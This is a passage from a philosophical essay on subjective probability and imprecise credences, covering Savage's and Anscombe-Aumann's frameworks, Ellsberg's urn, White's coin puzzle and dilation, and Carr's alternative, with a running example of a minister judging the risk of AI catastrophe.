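Savage's proof is hard partly because he had to construct a scale of probability from preferences alone. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann made this much easier by assuming that some chances are known. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares an act in their framework to a bet on a horse race that pays out in roulette tickets instead of cash. The race represents the uncertain events, and the roulette wheel has known chances.

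Their axioms include completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence requires that a person who prefers f to g also prefers a lottery that gives her f with some chance, and h otherwise, to the same lottery with g in place of f. She must also rank the roulette tickets in the same way whichever horse wins. Together with a continuity condition, and provided she is not indifferent to everything, these axioms fix her credences about the race.

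For example, suppose a betting slip gives a bettor a ticket with a 60% chance of a prize if Comet wins, and a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize if Comet loses. If her credence that Comet will win is p, her probability of getting the prize is 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p). If she is indifferent between the slip and a 30% ticket, then 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3, so p = 0.25.

A theory that claims not to need chances can still start with a roulette wheel, because the wheel can be any device whose chances she knows and has nothing to do with the race. In a review of theories of this kind, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn calls the known chances "extraneous scaling probabilities". *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) shows how to define similar mixtures of acts from a person's preferences alone, so the wheel is convenient but not necessary.

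The simplest version of the method uses an urn. Suppose the minister wants to know her credence that parliament will pass an AI licensing law by the end of next year. One bet pays her £100 if it does. Another pays her £100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 1,000 balls is red. She prefers the bet on the urn if 500 or 300 of the balls are red, and the bet on the law if only 100 are. She keeps adjusting the number of red balls until, at 220, she is indifferent between the bets. She knows that the chance of red is 0.22, so by the principal principle her credence in red is 0.22. Since the prizes are equal and she is indifferent, her credence that the law will pass is also 0.22.

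The number of red balls has no bearing on what parliament will do. Likewise, if somebody says she is as confident of AI catastrophe as she is of drawing a red ball from 1,000 balls of which 50 are red, she has made her opinion precise but has given no reason to share it.

The method can also fail to find a single number. Perhaps the minister cannot choose between the bets when the urn holds anywhere from 150 to 300 red balls. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding £1 to the prize for the bet on the law. If she was exactly indifferent at 220, the extra pound should make her prefer that bet. If she still cannot choose at 220, or at 180 or 260, her preferences are incomplete, and the method gives only a range for her credence.

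### A bet nobody can collect

The urn method fails for extinction. A bet that pays in 2100 only if humanity is extinct is worth nothing to the minister, because neither she nor her heirs could collect. She would rather bet on drawing the single red ball from an urn of 1,000, since she or her heirs might be alive to collect that prize. The method therefore implies that her credence in extinction by 2100 is below 0.001, whatever it really is.

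Betting on survival does not help. That bet is worth (1 − q)u. An urn bet whose chance of winning is s is worth only s(1 − q)u, because its prize is also worthless if humanity is extinct. The two are equal when

(1 − q)u = s(1 − q)u

and this requires s = 1. The urn would have to contain nothing but red balls. She would appear certain that humanity will survive even if q were 0.4.

The difficulty affects the theorem as well as the practical test. Savage's framework assumes that states have no value of their own and that only the consequences attached to them matter. Wallace notes an objection by the philosopher James Joyce that no choice of consequence could make the state "the Earth is destroyed" harmless. Ramsey's method had a related restriction, because it started from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one the person does not care about for its own sake. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical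 Neutrality* offers a representation theorem that does not need such propositions. This may repair the theory, but the practical problem remains, because no one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

A loan avoids part of the problem because the sceptic pays before the outcome is known. Suppose he gives the minister £100 now, and she promises to repay £125 in ten years if humanity still exists. Leaving aside interest, she breaks even if q, her credence in extinction within ten years, satisfies (1 − q) × 125 = 100, so q = 0.2. But people who need cash also accept loans on poor terms, so it would be hard to tell how much her acceptance reflected her credence in extinction and how much it reflected a need for money.

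We might learn more from her choice of policy. If she is exactly indifferent about the invented policy with the 2% threshold, her credence in catastrophe is 2%. But that threshold depends on the utilities we assume, so we would have to know hers first.

She could also ask herself, with no prize at stake, whether extinction by 2100 or drawing a red ball is more likely. This still uses the urn as a scale but no longer infers her credence from her choices. That loss is small for a subjectivist who thinks credences are real opinions and bets are one way of measuring them, but serious for anyone who defines credence as a disposition to bet.

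### Doing nothing is also a choice

The most practical argument for using credences is that the minister cannot avoid deciding. If she postpones the rules until someone finds an objective probability, companies will go on building systems without rules, which also has consequences. Keynes observed that the need to act makes people behave as if they had probabilities. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks people are right to use the best probabilities they can get.

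His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had impaired the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of this danger months before. The day before the launch, they argued for a delay, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected angrily, the managers overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead.

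NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that the NASA engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For a crew of seven, those figures imply 0.00007 and 0.07 expected deaths per launch. Nobody had run large statistical trials to find out which was right. Price argues that risk managers often have to extract disputed and imprecise probabilities from expert judgement, and that when a choice is unavoidable there is "no alternative to working with these rough materials."

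He admits that Boisjoly's team had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet designed future AI. He regards the difference in evidence as one of degree, but it is a large one, because the engineers could study real seals and earlier launches. We also remember *Challenger* because it exploded, and we easily forget warnings that came to nothing. The case shows that a decision-maker can be badly wrong to dismiss expert judgement for lack of statistics, but it is much weaker evidence that expert judgement about AI catastrophe is accurate.

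The blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that a company cannot go bankrupt enough times to give us a frequency, yet investors do not ignore the possibility. Their guesses help set an exact price for its shares. But investors have two advantages over people who forecast extinction: they lose money when they are wrong, and they can learn from the many other companies that fail.

Having to choose does not by itself give the minister an exact credence or a reason to trust one. If she adopts the hypothetical policy, she acts like someone whose credence in catastrophe is above 2%, and if she rejects it, like someone with a lower credence. But she could have made either choice by tossing a coin, in which case we could infer nothing about her beliefs from it.

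### Deciding only once

Expected utility is an average, and many people suspect that averages make sense only for decisions one can repeat. A casino can rely on the average because it takes thousands of bets. If humanity doesn't survive, it can't make up for the loss later.

The earlier bet costs 0.60 and pays 1 if a ball drawn from an urn that is three quarters red turns out to be red. Someone who plays it 100 times, replacing the ball each time, loses money overall only if she draws fewer than 60 red balls, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. That low probability seems an excellent reason to play the series. But she plays the series only once, and she could lose. If probabilities gave no guidance about a single event, they would give none about this series either.

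Savage's argument does not depend on repetition, because its axioms apply to preferences about single acts. The theory also allows for the fact that an agent has only one try. If she would refuse an even bet between doubling her savings and losing them, her utilities will reflect this, with the loss lowering her utility by more than the gain would raise it.

Some subjectivists would add that a life contains many different gambles, so even unique ones tend to average out. This is reasonable advice about jobs and investments, but it gives little support for using expected utility when the risk is extinction, which would leave no later gambles to balance it. For AI catastrophe, the case for expected utility therefore has to rest on the axioms. Anyone who thinks a single irreversible decision calls for special caution, beyond what utilities can express, will have to reject one of the axioms,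 most likely the sure-thing principle.

### Coherent but wrong

The axioms put few limits on what a person can believe. As Wallace remarks, they allow someone to give zero probability to the sun rising tomorrow. Gilboa and colleagues describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He gives no credence to the possibility that he lacks talent, so when he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He can obey all of Savage's axioms and revise his beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule while remaining completely deluded.

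The axioms likewise allow credences of both 0.001 and 0.5 in AI catastrophe, and the two ministers who hold them would make opposite decisions about the invented policy.

A subjectivist can compare coherence with logical consistency. A person's beliefs may be consistent and mostly false, and nobody thinks that this refutes logic. To criticise the minister's credence of 0.5, we should ask what evidence led her to it and whether she would revise it if she had more. Followers of I.J. Good and Savage can welcome these questions without claiming that the axioms answer them.

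The reply is sound, but if it has to rely on the evidence, then coherence alone gives the minister's credence no authority, least of all over citizens who do not share it. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) compare the axioms with the moral principle of treating equals equally, which someone can satisfy by being cruel to everyone.

### Must a rational person have a preference?

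Gilboa and his co-authors also think that Savage asks too much, and they object mainly to completeness. The usual defence of completeness, the argument from necessity, is that a person has to choose and that whatever she chooses counts as what she prefers. They accept this for preferences that merely describe behaviour, but they find no compelling argument for completeness when it applies to choices that a person can defend with reasons. Transitivity can supply a reason, since her grounds for preferring f to g and g to h combine into grounds for preferring f to h. Completeness requires her to rank f and g without giving her any grounds for the ranking.

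Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Bob, who must say how he would bet on a nuclear war in Asia within five years. They think it would be irrational for him to have a preference before he has considered how likely the war is. If so, he needs a credence before he can form the preference, and he cannot use Savage's theorem to work out his credence from his preferences.

In the later paper, Gilboa and colleagues imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They deny that she could rationally pick some probabilities and act on them. She might instead follow a default, such as common medical practice, or choose the option whose worst case is least bad. They accept that following a default can be a mere bias towards the status quo, and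 that the worst-case rule can violate the sure-thing principle. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational, and that a person may have to give up some coherence to have beliefs she can justify.

They also doubt that the axioms are as compelling for large decisions as for small ones. To apply Savage's theorem to the minister, we need states that specify what would happen under every policy open to her, such as "catastrophe without the rules, but none with them". She will see only the result of the policy she picks, so she can never find out which state was true. The sure-thing principle, which is easy to accept for coloured balls in an urn, is harder to accept when it concerns events that nobody could observe.

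Subjectivists have a good answer to part of this, which is that the alternatives to a credence also require judgement. For AI, "keep the status quo" could mean adding no new rules or not building more powerful systems, and these defaults lead to opposite policies. Under a worst-case rule that considers a range of probabilities, someone must set the top of the range. For the invented policy, a top of 20% favours adoption and a top of 1% favours rejection, so the minister would have to defend that figure much as she would a credence.

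They can also deny that the minister's number is arbitrary. She has test results, arguments and the record of other technologies, and can say which of them influenced her estimate. Her case is different from the example given by Gilboa and his colleagues, who ask what probability we should give to all "cydophines" being "abordites", two words they made up. It would indeed be silly to answer 72.3% to that question, with nothing to base it on.

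A harder objection is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Bayesian may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and for an untested coin. The subjectivist replies that the difference appears when she learns more. One more head will hardly change her credence for the first coin. If she began by treating every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely, one head will raise her credence in heads on its next toss to two thirds. Gilboa and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that it doesn't solve the problem, because she now has to justify her initial credences about the biases. They are right, but the reply does show that a Bayesian can represent the difference between the coins.

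How much the dispute over completeness matters to the minister depends on which credences her evidence allows. If it rules out any credence below 5%, the invented policy passes at every value she could reasonably hold, and she can adopt it without settling on one. If the evidence is compatible with both 1% and 5%, her choice depends on a credence that the evidence does not determine. Savage's axioms still require her to have a preference, while Gilboa and his co-authors would let her admit that she has no reason for one.

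## The case that sharp credences need known chances

Gilboa and his co-authors doubt that a rational person must always have a preference, while some philosophers doubt that she must always have an exact credence. In these philosophers' view, a minister who does not know the chance of AI catastrophe should not be 5% confident of it, or confident to any other exact degree, even if she could be persuaded to name a price for a bet. People sometimes confuse this claim about belief with a claim about action, that we act well only if the probabilities we act on are objectively correct, but a person can accept either claim and reject the other.

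### Acting well and acting on the right probabilities

Richard Bradley mentions the claim about action at the start of *Chance as a Guide to Life*, and refers readers to D.H. Mellor and to Helen Beebee and David Papineau. On this view, coherent credences that fit the evidence are not enough, because an act based on them may fail to maximise expected benefit if they are inaccurate.

Suppose 30% of the balls in an urn are red. A gambler who doesn't know this draws ten balls, replacing each, and by luck eight of them are red. She reasons well from this sample, becomes 70% confident that the next ball will be red, and pays 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it is. She expects to gain 0.10 on average, but because the chance of red is 30%, the bet loses 0.30 on average.

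A subjectivist can agree that the bet is bad and still deny that buying it was irrational. Telling people to act on the actual chances also has a problem. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin to choose between an urn of red balls and an urn of black ones, and keeps the result to himself. The gambler can take £80, or she can name a colour, winning £100 if the next ball has that colour and losing £100 if it doesn't. The urn is already chosen, so the chance of red is now 0 or 1, and naming the right colour is certain to bring £100. Judged by the actual chances, taking the £80 is therefore never the best act, yet it is plainly the sensible one because she has no idea which colour to name.

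So the claim about action may be right about what makes a decision the best one available, but it is poor advice for someone who doesn't know the chances. If no objective chance exists for AI catastrophe, the claim implies nothing about whether the minister's policy is right, so it gives her no reason to reject it.

### The chance grounding thesis

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2009), Roger White stated the claim about belief more precisely in order to attack it, and called it the chance grounding thesis. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes his wording: "Only on the basis of known chances can one legitimately have sharp credences." According to the thesis, when the chances are not known, a person's credence should spread over all the chances that her evidence leaves open.

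If the minister's evidence leaves open any chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, her credence should be that whole range. If it leaves open every chance, her credence should run from 0 to 1. But if she is sure that the catastrophe has no objective chance, the thesis still rules out a sharp credence, even though there are no possible chances to set the range. Like the principal principle, the thesis does not determine what her credence should be when the event has no objective chance.

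An example that Carr takes from the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the motive for the thesis. A stranger stops you in the street and pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? Nothing seems to favour 0.44 over 0.21 or 0.78. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise credences, who thought that an exact judgement on such evidence would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson compare such a judgement to reading 4:03 on a digital clock and believing that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds.

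Some people who find such cases compelling don't accept the strict thesis. Carr distinguishes those who think any evidence short of a known chance calls for an imprecise credence from those who reserve imprecision for evidence that is very thin or strongly conflicting, as when experts who share the same evidence remain deeply divided. The minister's credence should probably be imprecise on either view, but on the more moderate view that depends on how thin or conflicting her evidence is.

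### Belief as a committee

Using ranges to represent imprecise credences is an old idea, and Mahtani finds versions of it in Keynes's 1921 book and in many later writers. The usual model today is a set of probability functions, each of which is sharp. Carr describes the set as a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If every function gives a proposition a probability above 0.5, the person is more confident than not that it is true. If only some do, she has no settled opinion.

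According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way for her to update on new evidence is to replace each function with its probabilities conditional on that evidence, and to drop any function that gave the evidence a probability of zero.

The range of values for a proposition leaves out some of the information in the set. Suppose the minister's credence in catastrophe by 2050 runs from 1% to 10%, and by 2100 from 2% to 20%. Each function in her set gives catastrophe by 2100 the higher probability, so she thinks it more likely, but the overlapping ranges alone do not show this. This loss of information matters a good deal to the dispute about White's coin puzzle.

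### Joyce's three urns

James Joyce, the philosopher who has defended this model at the greatest length, used urns to argue that some evidence calls for a sharp credence and some does not. In a simple version, each of three urns holds ten balls, each either black or white, and you are about to draw one ball from each urn.

You know that Urn A holds five black balls. The chance of black is 0.5, so the principal principle requires a credence of 0.5.

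Somebody picked Urn B at random from a row of eleven, which held 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 black balls. You don't know which one you have, but each had a chance of 1/11 of being picked. The expected-chance rule gives

(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1) / 11 = 0.5

You know only that Urn C holds ten balls. Any number of them may be black, and you have no known chances to weight these possibilities by. Joyce thinks your credence should include every value that the chance of drawing a black ball might have, so here it ranges from 0 to 1.

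A subjectivist who gives each possible mixture in Urn C the same weight will have a credence of 0.5 for all three urns. As with the tested and untested coins, she can still tell Urn A from the others by how much new draws would change her mind. But she can't tell B from C this way, because her probabilities for the two are identical and any series of draws would change them in the same way, even though she knows where B's weights come from and made up C's. Comparing B with C gives a better argument for imprecise credences than the usual comparison between a fair coin and an untested one.

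Urn B also shows that Joyce does not hold the chance grounding thesis in its strictest form. Once somebody has picked the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 1, and you don't know it, yet Joyce thinks your credence should be sharp. A comment in an online discussion, *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, points to a similar case of Joyce's, in which someone draws a coin from an urn where every coin biased to one side is matched by a coin equally biased to the other. The coin's own bias is unknown, but Joyce says your credence should be exactly one half. Carr suggests that Joyce accepts sharp credences where a person knows only a higher-order chance, meaning the chance of getting a coin with one bias or another. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows either the chance itself or a higher-order chance.

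### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a set of choices that no single probability function can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and each bet pays as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| 2 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| 3 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
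| 4 | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 for bet 1 and 2/3 for bet 4.

Let P be any probability function, and set the utility of £100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. The expected utility of each bet is then the probability of winning it. If you prefer bet 1 to bet 2 because it has the higher expected utility, then

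P(red) > P(black)

If you prefer bet 4 to bet 3 for the same reason, then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. So no probability function fits both preferences.

A set of probability functions can fit these choices. In the set, P(red) is fixed at 1/3 and P(black) ranges from 0 to 2/3. The probability of winning is then exactly 1/3 for bet 1, from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2, from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3, and exactly 2/3 for bet 4. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose as most people do, but this doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

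The example is good evidence about how people choose. As an argument about how they should, it is weaker. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since bets 3 and 4 differ from bets 1 and 2 only by paying £100 on yellow, and a follower of Savage will call them a mistake. She can also point out that the ignorance is easy to escape. Suppose you toss a fair coin, and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds b black balls, your chance of winning is

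½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3

Your chance of winning no longer depends on the unknown b, and is the same as if you had bet on red. If you disliked betting on black because you didn't know the chance, a toss that has nothing to do with the urn has apparently removed that objection.

### Waving a hand over the urns

White's first objection to the chance grounding thesis relies on the same oddity. In a simple version, ten urns stand in a row. Five contain only black balls and five only white, and you know nothing about their order. If you take the third urn because it is nearest, the chance of drawing black from it is 0 or 1 and you can't tell which, so under the thesis your credence must cover both. Now suppose you instead shut your eyes, point at random, and land on the third urn. Your chance of ending up with black balls was one half, so your credence may be sharp. But you have learned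 nothing about the third urn, and it seems absurd that pointing at random could justify a sharp credence about what is in it.

A defender can reply that the random gesture gives you assurance that an urn's position did not influence your choice. Without it, whoever arranged the urns might have skewed your choice by putting the white ones where people tend to reach. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random for much the same reason. Joyce's verdict on Urn B needs this reply, because it too relies on a random choice to make the sharp credence legitimate.

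I think the reply works for Joyce but not for the strict thesis.

On a strict reading, only the current chance counts, and once your finger has stopped, the chance of black is 0 or 1 again. Your credence would then have to spread out as soon as you touched the urn, and no amount of randomising would justify a sharp one. White can still challenge Joyce with the case of a person who has no reason to suspect the arranger of favouring either colour. Whether that person may treat the colours as equally likely depends on the principle of indifference, which White defends and Joyce rejects.

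### White's coin puzzle

Philosophers have discussed the second objection far more. Let p be a proposition on which you have no evidence, such as a sentence in a language you can't read. A friend knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Then he paints over the heads and tails designs, so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses the coin. It lands with "p" facing up.

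Write P for your credences before the toss and P⁺ for your credences after you have seen the result. White lists five claims, each of which looks right to someone who favours imprecise credences:

1. P(p) is the whole range from 0 to 1, because you have no evidence about p.
2. P(heads) = 1/2, because the coin is fair.
3. P⁺(p) = P⁺(heads), because "p" is on the heads side exactly if p is true.
4. P⁺(p) = P(p), because the toss of a fair coin is no evidence about p.
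5. P⁺(heads) = P(heads), because seeing "p" is no evidence about which side is heads.

These claims can't all be true. By claims 1 and 4, your credence in p after the toss is still the whole range. By claims 2 and 5, your credence in heads is still 1/2. Claim 3 requires these two credences to be equal. White gives up claim 1 and concludes that your credence in p should have been 1/2 from the start.

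The standard model gives up claim 5 instead. Take any function P in your set. The coin shows "p" if p is true and it landed heads, or if p is false and it landed tails. In symbols, it shows "p" exactly when p ↔ heads, where the arrow means that both are true or both false. The toss is fair and independent of p, so

P(p ↔ heads) = ½ × P(p) + ½ × (1 − P(p)) = ½

P(heads | p ↔ heads) = P(p and heads) / P(p ↔ heads) = ½P(p) / ½ = P(p)

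A function that gave p a probability of 0.1 now gives heads 0.1, and one that gave p 0.9 now gives heads 0.9. Since your set contains functions with every value for p, your credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which is called dilation. If the coin had shown "not p", each function would have given heads 1 − P(p), and your credence would have spread over the same range. So you can be sure before you look that looking will replace your credence of 1/2 with the whole range, even though you know the coin is fair.

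### Is dilation a mistake?

Joyce accepts the dilation and rejects claim 5, because seeing "p" is relevant to heads. Before you looked, you could reason about the toss on its own. Now you know the coin landed heads exactly if p is true. Since you know nothing about p, that ignorance carries over to heads.

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about this story, because learning that two propositions have the same truth value has surprising results for sharp credences too. By the same derivation, if you had a sharp credence of 0.9 in p, seeing "p" would raise your credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and claim 5 would be false again. With sharp credences, claims 2 to 5 are consistent only if your credence in p is exactly 1/2. White can answer that someone who is 90% confident of p has evidence about p, which becomes evidence about heads, whereas you have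 no evidence about p. That distinction is fair, but it means that claim 5 needs an argument specific to total ignorance, and can't rest on the general idea that the writing on a coin is irrelevant to how it landed.

Another version of the complaint uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you know what you will rationally believe later, you should believe it now. You know that your credence in heads will soon be the whole range, so by Reflection it should be the whole range already, even though the coin is fair. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this makes Joyce's account untenable unless its defenders have a compelling reason to reject Reflection.

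The defence is that the two outcomes would leave you in different states of belief that have the same range. If "p" comes up, a function with P(p) = 0.1 moves to 0.1 for heads; if "not p" comes up, it moves to 0.9. These results are equally probable and average 0.5, the function's starting value. Every function in the set therefore obeys Reflection, and only the ranges seem to violate it. Topey maintains that Joyce's account fails, but the defence at least shifts the argument to whether Reflection should apply to ranges, to functions or to the set as a whole.

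In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examine two ways of avoiding dilation: changing the rule for updating, and restricting which sets of functions count as reasonable. White's puzzle is awkward for both. One natural change to the rule, keeping only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability, would eliminate none of them, because every function gave "p" a probability of exactly 1/2. A restriction on sets would have to exclude any set whose values for p spread out on both sides of 1/2, but such sets represent the state of mind that imprecise credences are supposed to capture.

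Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler proposed general conditions meant to characterise when dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) found counterexamples to some of them in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*.

A 2025 reply, *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*, questions the assumption that your credences now are by definition the result of updating the ones you had a moment ago. If they are not, you need not follow each credence function from before the toss to after it. This removes one reason for dilation, but it can't restore all five claims. Once you have seen "p", you must give p and heads the same credence, and since their credences differed before, at least one must change.

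### A hundred coins

White also imagines your friend playing the game a hundred times, with a hundred sentences you can't read. Each time, after you have seen which side is up, he offers you a bet that costs £1 and returns £3 if the coin landed heads. If your credence in heads were still 1/2, you should accept. But your credence has dilated, and some functions in your set now give heads a probability below 1/3, at which the bet loses money on average. If you are cautious, you will refuse the bet each time.

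About half of a hundred fair coins land heads, so accepting every bet would bring a profit of around £50. You would lose money only if 33 or fewer landed heads, and the probability of that is less than one in a thousand. It looks foolish to turn down these bets because of some writing you can't understand.

Before the first toss, every function in an imprecise person's set gives heads a probability of 1/2 each time, so a policy of accepting is best according to all of them. She can make the money if she commits in advance, but she can't easily explain why she should need to. After the hundred tosses, her set contains functions that gave a low probability to every one of the sentences now facing up, and on these functions the expected number of tails is close to a hundred. By the unanimity rule, she is no longer confident that about half the coins landed heads. Joyce's reply is that the person's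 ignorance of p now extends to heads. This is plausible for one coin, but it is much less plausible that ignorance of a hundred unrelated sentences should make her doubt that about half of a hundred fair tosses landed heads.

The objection is strongest against credences that range from 0 to 1. If her values for each sentence ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, every function would still assign heads a probability above 1/3, and she would accept all the bets.

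### Too ignorant to learn

Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that maximal ranges, which run from 0 to 1 inclusive, conflict with plausible comparisons of confidence and sometimes make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose one urn holds only green marbles, and you know nothing about the contents of another. You should surely be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if your credence for the second urn is maximally imprecise, some function in your set gives green a probability of 1 there too, so the functions don't all make green more likely from the first urn.

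The trouble with learning shows up with a coin of unknown bias. Imagine that each function treats the coin as if it had already seen a certain number of heads, a, and of tails, b. After n further tosses, of which h land heads, its probability for heads on the next toss is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the coin lands heads 100 times in a row. A function that began with a = 1 and b = 99,999 now gives heads a probability of 101/100,100, or about 0.1%. If your set contains functions that start as close as you like to 0 and to 1, and that respond as slowly as you like to evidence, your credence will still stretch almost from 0 to 1, and no finite run of tosses will narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

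Seamus Bradley argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that a large class of imprecise credences does not suffer from this problem. One way to avoid it in the example is to cap a + b, which limits how strongly a function can resist evidence, though the choice of cap then has to be defended. If a + b is at most 10, the lowest probability in the set after 100 heads is 100/110, or about 91%, so you have learned a great deal.

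### Carr's alternative

Defenders of imprecise credences argue that nothing in the evidence about the jellyfish and the toothpaste could favour a credence of 0.44 over 0.45. Carr thinks this argument fails because imprecise credences have the same problem. Nothing in that evidence seems to favour the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001 either.

They might say that both ranges are permissible. But then a defender of sharp credences can say that both 0.44 and 0.45 are permissible, which removes the original complaint. They might say instead that the only permissible range is from 0 to 1 unless one knows the chances. Carr replies that she has never seen a perfectly fair coin, so almost every uncertain opinion would have to be maximally imprecise, yet people can surely be more confident of one thing than another without knowing any chances. For the minister, the decisive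 weakness of the strict thesis is that it would rule out sharp credences about nearly everything she has to decide, not just about AI catastrophe.

They could also say that the range has blurred edges. To model the blur, they would have to weight the functions in the set by how well each fits the evidence. Carr points out that an ordinary person's credences about which probability her evidence supports already supply such weights. The weighted set is then an ordinary sharp credence together with uncertainty about what one ought to believe.

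Carr recommends this view. She thinks poor evidence about toothpaste calls for ordinary uncertainty about how confident we should be, given the evidence, rather than a special, smeared-out kind of belief. You could have a credence of 0.5 in black for both Urn B and Urn C in Joyce's example, but doubt very much that 0.5 is the right credence only for Urn C. Carr can therefore describe the difference between the urns that the equal weights didn't show.

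Joyce argues that sharp credences commit us to too much. Suppose you treat every bias of a mystery coin as equally likely. Then every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, has a probability of 1/101. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, very slightly more than the 1/6 probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough about the coin to say that betting on the die instead would be a mistake. Carr answers that you don't. You have a credence, but you may be quite unsure whether your evidence justifies it, and a credence of 0.5 in heads doesn't commit you to a chance of 0.5.

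Some philosophers hold that the evidence may not support a proposition to any exact degree, so Carr's agent has nothing to be uncertain about. Carr replies with an analogy. Suppose I promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you wear a pair that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I ought to pay you in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near you. Likewise, if it is indeterminate which credence the evidence requires, it doesn't follow that the evidence requires an indeterminate credence.

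Hájek and Smithson argue instead from the possibility that some chances are indeterminate. They think that if the chance of an event were no more exact than "between 0.2 and 0.5", a natural extension of the principal principle would require a credence covering the same range. Carr answers that an equally natural extension would require only that the credence lie somewhere in that range.

Her view also makes decisions simpler. She suggests that a person who has to act should go by her credence in the outcome, and not by her credence that this credence is rational. Some philosophers add that the two should be linked, so that a credence in the outcome is the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be so. Suppose the minister is 50% confident that her evidence supports a credence of 1% in catastrophe, 30% confident that it supports 5%, and 20% confident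 that it supports 20%. The average is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06

At 6% she should adopt the invented policy, since its threshold was 2%. But these weights are no better supported than the endpoints of a range would be, and she may be just as unsure of them. A colleague who is 95% confident that the evidence supports 1%, and 5% confident that it supports 5%, gets an average of 1.2% and should reject the policy. Carr doesn't say which of them is right. Carr thinks that when the evidence is this poor, rationality requires us to withhold judgement about which credences are rational, and that a theory that also specified those credences would undermine itself.

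## Whether the principal principle yields equal credences under ignorance

Carr would let the minister and her colleague disagree, at 6% and 1.2%, without saying which is right. Objective Bayesians think at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. They hold that a rational person's credences should favour possibilities to the same degree as her evidence does, even when she knows no chances. If her evidence favours no possibility over the others, she should follow the principle of indifference and give them all equal credence. For Joyce's Urn C, whose mixture is unknown, that means a credence of exactly 0.5 in drawing black.

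Many philosophers accept the principal principle but distrust the principle of indifference. They match their credences to chances where those are known, and think that elsewhere people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree. White and, later, James Hawthorne and three co-authors argued that these views can't be combined, because anyone who matches her credences to known frequencies or chances is committed to equal credences under ignorance. If they are right, the principal principle also constrains beliefs about events that have no objective chances.

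### Equal credences as a form of caution

Some objective Bayesians defend equal credences without mentioning chance. Gallow's *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* describes two such defences, both of which appeal to caution. Pettigrew argues that equal credences minimise your worst possible inaccuracy. Suppose you have no evidence about a proposition F, and again measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. A credence of 0.1 has an inaccuracy of 0.01 if F is false and 0.81 if F is true. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 either way, and every other credence is more inaccurate than that in one of the two cases. Jon Williamson, one of Hawthorne's co-authors, argued that equal credences also limit the worst loss you can expect from acting on them, and offered a further argument in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (2018).

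This kind of caution can be expensive. A minister who set her credence in AI catastrophe at 0.5 to limit her worst possible error would pay up to 250 units for the invented policy, which halves the probability of a 1,000-unit loss. A subjectivist will also ask why the minister should protect herself against the worst case when she thinks it unlikely. These defences persuade people who already believe that ignorance calls for caution, so an argument from a premise nearly everyone accepts would be much more useful.

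### From frequencies to equal credences

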